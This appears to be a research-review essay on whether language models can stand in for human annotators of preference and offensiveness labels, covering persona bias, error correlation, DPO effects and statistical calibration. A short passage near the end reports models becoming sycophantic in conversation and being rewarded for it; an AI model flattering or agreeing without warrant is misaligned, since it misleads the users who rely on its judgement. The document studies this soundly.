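Many of these labels are preferences, in which an annotator picks the best of two or more responses to the same request. Developers use these choices in feedback training. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that major AI companies employ full-time teams of annotators. In 2022, Anthropic's Constitutional AI method replaced some human labels with feedback from a model. A year later, AlpacaFarm used models to simulate human comparisons so that researchers could test training methods cheaply.

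Models also rate how safe or offensive a text is, and some researchers have them judge as particular people would. *P-GenRM* (2026) includes a prompt for a model to pick the better of two responses for a given user and explain the choice. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) trains an assistant on interactions with a large panel of personas, which are descriptions of people for a model to play. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PRISM-X* that researchers usually test personalized systems on simulated users too.

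### From polls to ratings

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) likens building a preference dataset to conducting a survey, because a narrow choice of annotators can bias the models trained on their labels. If the comparison holds, the tests of simulated polls suggest an argument against simulated annotators:

1. Many ratings depend on the rater's opinions.
2. A model that misestimates opinions in polls will also misestimate the ratings that depend on them.
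3. The errors will go in the same direction, so polls can show which way the ratings will be wrong.

### Which ratings depend on opinion

Everyone who checks whether a response gives the right date for a battle should reach the same answer. If two annotators disagree, at least one is wrong, and a researcher can test a simulated annotator against a reference book. Polls provide no evidence of how well it will check facts like these.

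No authoritative source defines what is offensive. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), people rated how harmful they found a set of images, from 0 (completely safe) to 4 (completely unsafe). Black raters averaged 1.20 and White raters 0.77. When they rated how harmful *other* people would find the images, the averages were 1.35 and 1.15, so the gap fell by more than half. A model that estimates how harmful people in general find an image may therefore fail to match raters' own judgements.

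Demographic differences between annotators still explain little of their disagreement about what is offensive. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, found in three collections of ratings that no single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in people's labels for the same text. Overall agreement was 63 to 71%, and two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

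Many preference labels mix fact and opinion, since one response may be more accurate and the other more tactful. The argument from polls applies only to matters of opinion, such as which response is more tactful.

### Whether errors in polls carry over

Bang and colleagues measured errors on polls and on ratings in the same unit. They define a model's worth as the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would give an equally accurate estimate:

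r = V / G,

where V is the average variance of one person's answer and G is the model's average squared error, both summed over the answer options. On a question that splits the public 60–40, a worth of 23 respondents corresponds to a typical miss of about 10 percentage points.

The researchers tested sixteen models on 961 questions from older surveys and 250 questions from polls that began between October 1 and November 6, 2026, after every model's training had ended. The models were equivalent to 6 to 23 respondents on the older surveys and 7 to 49 on the new polls. The new polls were easier because most came from the United States and Western Europe, where the models do best. Comparing older and new American questions gives a better idea of how much the models have memorized.

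| Worth in respondents | General Social Survey | Older Pew polls | New US polls | Afrobarometer (African countries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 345 | 79 | 54 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91 | 40 | 36 | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56 | 38 | 44 | 16 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27 | 18 | 16 | 7 |
| Equal share for every option | 7 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

GPT-6 Astra did about as well on new American polls as on old ones, so recall probably adds little to its scores. Claude Fable 5.2 did much better on the old ones, especially those from the General Social Survey, although the results for that survey cover only 21 questions.

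Accuracy also varied greatly between questions. The worst tenth of questions accounted for half of Fable's squared error, so its average worth is a poor guide to its accuracy on any one question. Using more models hardly helped, because they made similar mistakes. On the older surveys, all sixteen together were worth 25 respondents, and the best alone was worth 23. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93% of the time, so agreement between simulated annotators is poor evidence that they are right. For Fable, a panel of sixteen personas did no better than a direct request for percentages (22 respondents against 23).

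Bang and colleagues tested twelve models on preference labels, using 130 requests, each with four possible responses and at least 26 human annotators. Individual models were equivalent to between 5 and 14 annotators, and the twelve combined were equivalent to 16.

Models therefore seem to be about as inaccurate on preferences as on polls, and to share their errors on both. This fits with errors carrying over from polls to preferences, but it doesn't show that a model that is wrong about religion in polls will also be wrong about how people rate religious responses. A direct test would have the same people answer poll questions and rate responses on the same subjects, then check whether a model's errors on one predict its errors on the other. The outsider's view that Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found in models' opinions didn't appear when the models labelled text, which is some evidence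 against a simple link.

### Whether the errors go the same way

There is only weak evidence that models lean the same way when they estimate survey answers as when they respond to everyday requests. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared 21 models' responses to everyday requests with the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries, using the same two axes as Daryani's map of national values. In English, nearly all the models' responses leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. When Daryani's models estimated survey answers, three of the four also overstated self-expression, but three made countries slightly too traditional, which is the opposite of the secular-rational lean. The two studies used different models and countries, but a poll result alone would have been a poor guide to what the models write.

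Simulated annotators can also make errors that have no counterpart in a poll. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had models rate the politeness of workplace emails on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' average rating was 0.38, compared with 0.58 for people. Researchers could not have predicted this gap from surveys of political opinion, so they have to measure the direction of the error by comparing the models' ratings with people's.

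### Simulated groups of raters

Occhipinti and colleagues compared 23 open models with 971 human annotators, who had rated the politeness of emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments. They recorded the probability each model assigned to each point on a five-point scale, first without a description of the annotator and then with one. Without a description, every chat model matched White annotators better than Black or Asian ones, and college-educated annotators better than those with less education.

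Describing the annotator often made the match worse. The table shows average offensiveness ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, with the last two columns calculated from the first two.

| Group | Real difference from the average rater | Change in the models' rating | Error from using the human average | Error from adding the models' change to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | 0.052 | 0.028 |
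| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | 0.018 | 0.008 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | 0.003 | 0.013 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 | 0.003 | 0.036 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 | 0.006 | 0.010 |

The description "Black" raised the chat models' ratings by about 1.5 times the real difference. "Woman" also raised them, although women's real ratings were almost exactly average. The match with real ratings fell most for Black women, by 0.087 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The descriptions improved base models' match for every group, so Occhipinti and colleagues suggest that chat training causes the problem. Larger models matched people better overall but gained no more from the descriptions than smaller ones.

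Exaggeration alone can't explain why describing an annotator as Black made the match worse. If the models' average rating had been accurate, adding 0.080 would still have left a smaller error than ignoring the group difference. Adding it makes the average worse only if the models' ratings were already more than about 0.012 too high. This suggests taking the average from people and only the group difference from the model. The last column shows that this would have helped with Black and White annotators but hurt with the other groups.

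The best current models seem to do this better. On American polls, Claude Fable 5.2's estimate of a group's opinion was worth as much as polling 27 members of that group, while the real overall result alone was worth 15. When Bang and colleagues added the model's predicted group difference to the real overall result, the estimate was worth 116. When they put the overall result in the prompt, the model's estimate was worth 163.

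Wang, Zhang and colleagues are also more optimistic about averages. In their tests, describing the annotator hardly changed the accuracy of individual predictions (58.7% without a description, 58.8% or 58.9% with one). But when they averaged the predictions for each text, the squared error fell from 0.191 to 0.128. They explain this by splitting each label into three parts: what most people would say, how the person's group differs, and individual variation. Averaging over n people divides the variance of the individual part by n, which makes small group effects easier to see.

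Some of that gain may come from varying the descriptions, rather than from what they convey about groups. A model that sees only the text will usually give the same yes-or-no answer for every annotator, so its average will be close to 0 or 1. Varied descriptions produce varied answers, and therefore more moderate averages, even if the descriptions are uninformative. Repeating the test with shuffled descriptions would separate the two effects.

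Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for simulated annotators in *From Fallback to Frontline*. They asked models what percentage of a group would find a comment toxic, and compared the answers with labels from at least 50 members of the group. For women, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels. A model can match several people even when its estimate is well off, because individual labels vary so much. If 30% of a group find a comment toxic, one person's label has a variance of 0.21. An estimate that is 20 points off has a squared error of 0.04, which is about the expected squared error of the average of five people's labels.

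The models also estimated a group's opinion better than human guessers, including those from the same group. But the models' errors were larger for narrower and rarer groups, and people were better than most models at identifying which comments men and non-binary people would rate differently. Turning on a model's reasoning mode sometimes made its estimates worse, because the model shifted from estimating what people think to applying a definition of toxicity. However, Wang, Zhang and colleagues got better results when models reasoned about how the annotator's background might matter, so researchers have to test whether reasoning helps for each task.

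Simulating individuals is much harder. Kirk and colleagues had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four models and rank them, then had GPT-4o do the same using each person's profile. The simulation got the overall order of the four models nearly right. GPT-4o picked a person's favourite model 40% of the time when it read that person's conversations, and 32% of the time when it held its own. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, and people's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

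GPT-4o's rankings also depended on position. In its own conversations, it ranked the first model best 45% of the time and the last model best 7% of the time, while people ranked the model in each position best between 23% and 29% of the time. Newer models may do better, but more detailed profiles are unlikely to be enough. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) found that detailed personas gave much the same preferences as personas with no features.

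### What the errors would do to a trained model

Simulated respondents are too alike, and if simulated annotators are too, a trained model will learn that people agree more than they do. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B, but 95% of simulated annotators choose A. A common training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), ideally multiplies the model's odds of writing A instead of B by

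(p / (1 − p))^(1/β),

where p is the share of labels that favour A, and a smaller β lets training change the model more. If the model used to write A and B equally often and β is 1, it will now write A 60% of the time with human labels and 95% with simulated ones. But at β = 0.1, a common setting, even accurate human labels raise the figure to 98%. Simulated annotators would therefore worsen a loss of disagreement that preference training can cause anyway.

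Disagreement among annotators can also be lost before labeling begins, when the responses they choose between are too similar. Zhang and colleagues found that when a model wrote four responses to a request, 60 to 80% of the sets contained no response with traditional values or none with survival values, so annotators who wanted one couldn't choose it. Asking the model for four responses "that represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%.

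The damage from caricature depends on how developers use the ratings. In a panel where one rater in eight is Black, exaggerating Black raters' difference by 0.028 moves the panel's average by 0.0035. If a system instead adapts to each user's group, the full error would affect Black users, and the system might avoid subjects they are happy to discuss.

Safety tests with simulated users could also miss how sycophancy (flattery and unwarranted agreement) escalates between people and models. In Kirk's human conversations, when either the user or the model became more sycophantic, the other did too, but when simulated users became more sycophantic, the model became less so. Replacing human raters with simulated users wouldn't remove the incentive for sycophancy either, since simulated users rewarded sycophantic models about as much as people did.

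Finally, training on simulated labels can lock a model into the values of an earlier time. The evidence that current models lag years behind public opinion is weak, but every model's training data ends at a cutoff date. Kirk's participants discussed recent events that were missing from GPT-4o's training data. Where opinion is changing, labels from an older model reflect earlier opinion, and the error could last longer if developers use the trained model to label data for its successor.

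### Changing values in ProgressGym

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worry in *ProgressGym* about a larger-scale version of this persistence, which they call value lock-in. AI systems learn present-day values from people and then influence what people believe, which could entrench moral mistakes that nobody has noticed yet. For example, a system that learned its values from people in 1800 might have helped to preserve slavery.

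To study the problem, they collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and trained two Llama 3 models further on each century's text, making 18 in all. These models play the people of each century. Another model, the AI system under test, learns from their preferences, one century at a time. Qiu and colleagues summarise each model's values as 19 numbers, based on its answers to 5,104 moral questions, and use cosine similarity to compare models. They set three tasks:

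- *Follow:* keep up with each century's values.
- *Predict:* move towards the values of later centuries.
- *Coevolve:* do the same when the simulated people also learn from the AI system.

One approach updates the model on each century's preference labels. Another extrapolates the trend in past labels and trains the model on the result. With DPO, updating did slightly better at following (7.03 against 6.68) and predicting (31.7 against 30.1), while extrapolating did slightly better at coevolving (39.0 against 36.7). With an older training method, extrapolating sometimes did much better but sometimes left the model unable to follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory.

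The simulated people are the weak point. Like other fine-tuned models, they keep their knowledge of later periods, and Qiu and colleagues report that they have a limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. The scoring also treats any later values as progress, and steps of a century are too long for studying labels that are a few years out of date. A version based on the General Social Survey could use steps of a few years and real people's answers, but only for questions that pollsters asked.

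### Correcting simulated labels with human ones

Many researchers show that a model matches people on some tasks and then trust it on similar ones. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, argue that matching people on some tasks can't rule out systematic error. They cite a test on 156 published experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. The models also produced up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A test of successful experiments alone would have missed this.

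Hullman and colleagues recommend statistical calibration, which uses human labels on some of the items to correct the simulated labels on all of them:

estimate = simulated mean on all items + (human mean − simulated mean on the checked items).

Suppose a simulated annotator marks 70% of all responses as offensive. On a random subset, people mark 60% and the model marks 72%. The estimate is

0.70 + (0.60 − 0.72) = 0.58.

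If the checked items are a small random share of the total, the variance of this estimate is about

variance of (human label − simulated label) / n,

where n is the number of checked items. With 200 checked items and disagreement on 20% of them, the standard error is 3.0 points, compared with 3.5 for the human labels alone. If people and the model disagree on more than about 25% of the items, the correction makes the estimate noisier than ignoring the model.

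A method called prediction-powered inference avoids this by adjusting how much the model counts:

estimate = human mean + λ × (simulated mean on all items − simulated mean on the checked items).

With λ = 1 this is the same as the first formula, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. If the samples are large enough, choosing λ to minimise the variance makes the estimate at least as precise as one based on the human labels alone.

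Adding simulated answers to human ones has so far increased the effective sample size only slightly. Hullman and colleagues describe a study in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones was equivalent to collecting at most 1,275 more human decisions. In another study, the effective sample size grew by up to 14%. Gains of that size imply a correlation of only about 0.35 between the human and simulated answers. The simulation adds little if the human sample needed for the correction is already large enough to answer the question.

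The correction also fixes only an average, so the individual labels that developers train on keep their errors. In one simulation that Hullman and colleagues cite, labels that were 90% accurate still biased a regression result by about 30%, because the errors were related to the variable under study. Researchers can instead model the errors, for example by topic and group, and subtract the predicted error from each label, but they need enough human labels in every topic and group to do this.

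For items with only a few human labels, Bang and colleagues suggest counting the model as r extra people. If four of five annotators prefer response A, and a model worth 10 annotators estimates 50%, the combined estimate is

(5 × 80 + 10 × 50) / 15 = 60%.

This lowers the average error across many items, but unlike calibration it doesn't remove a bias that the model shows on all of them.

Calibration assumes that the checked items represent the rest and that the people who check them represent the intended public. Choosing the checked items at random ensures that the first assumption holds within a dataset, but nothing can ensure it for a period without polls. Suppose the worked example is about public opinion in 1925, and the 12-point gap comes from polls in 1937. The estimate of 58% is right only if the model's error was the same in both years. If the model was 25 points too high for 1925,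 the true figure is 45%, and the standard error would not reflect the 13-point error in the estimate.

### Deciding when to use simulated labels

1. *Separate fact from opinion.* Check factual labels against reference answers. Use the remaining steps for labels that depend on who gives them.
2. *Name the use.* Overall rankings and averages are the safest uses. Group averages need a separate test for each group, and current evidence doesn't support simulating an individual's preferences.
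3. *Collect human labels first.* Choose the items at random, recruit people from the intended public, and get several labels for each item. Have some people repeat the task to measure how consistent they are.
4. *Run the simulation on the same items.* Use the same wording and options, shuffle the order of the responses, and ask directly for percentages as well as for individual choices.
5. *Compare it with simple alternatives.* For a group, the model has to beat the average human rating. Check the spread of the answers as well as the average.
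6. *Correct the result and compare the standard errors.* If the corrected estimate is hardly more precise than the human labels alone, leave the model out.
7. *Before training on the labels, try them on a small model.* Train one copy on human labels and one on simulated labels, keeping the percentages instead of only the winning response. Then have new human raters compare the two copies, with separate results for each group.
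8. *Repeat the check* when the annotator model changes, when the subject changes, or when events may have moved opinion. Where nobody can collect human labels, as for past decades without polls or groups that pollsters left out, treat the simulated labels as a hypothesis and don't train on them as if they were people's views.
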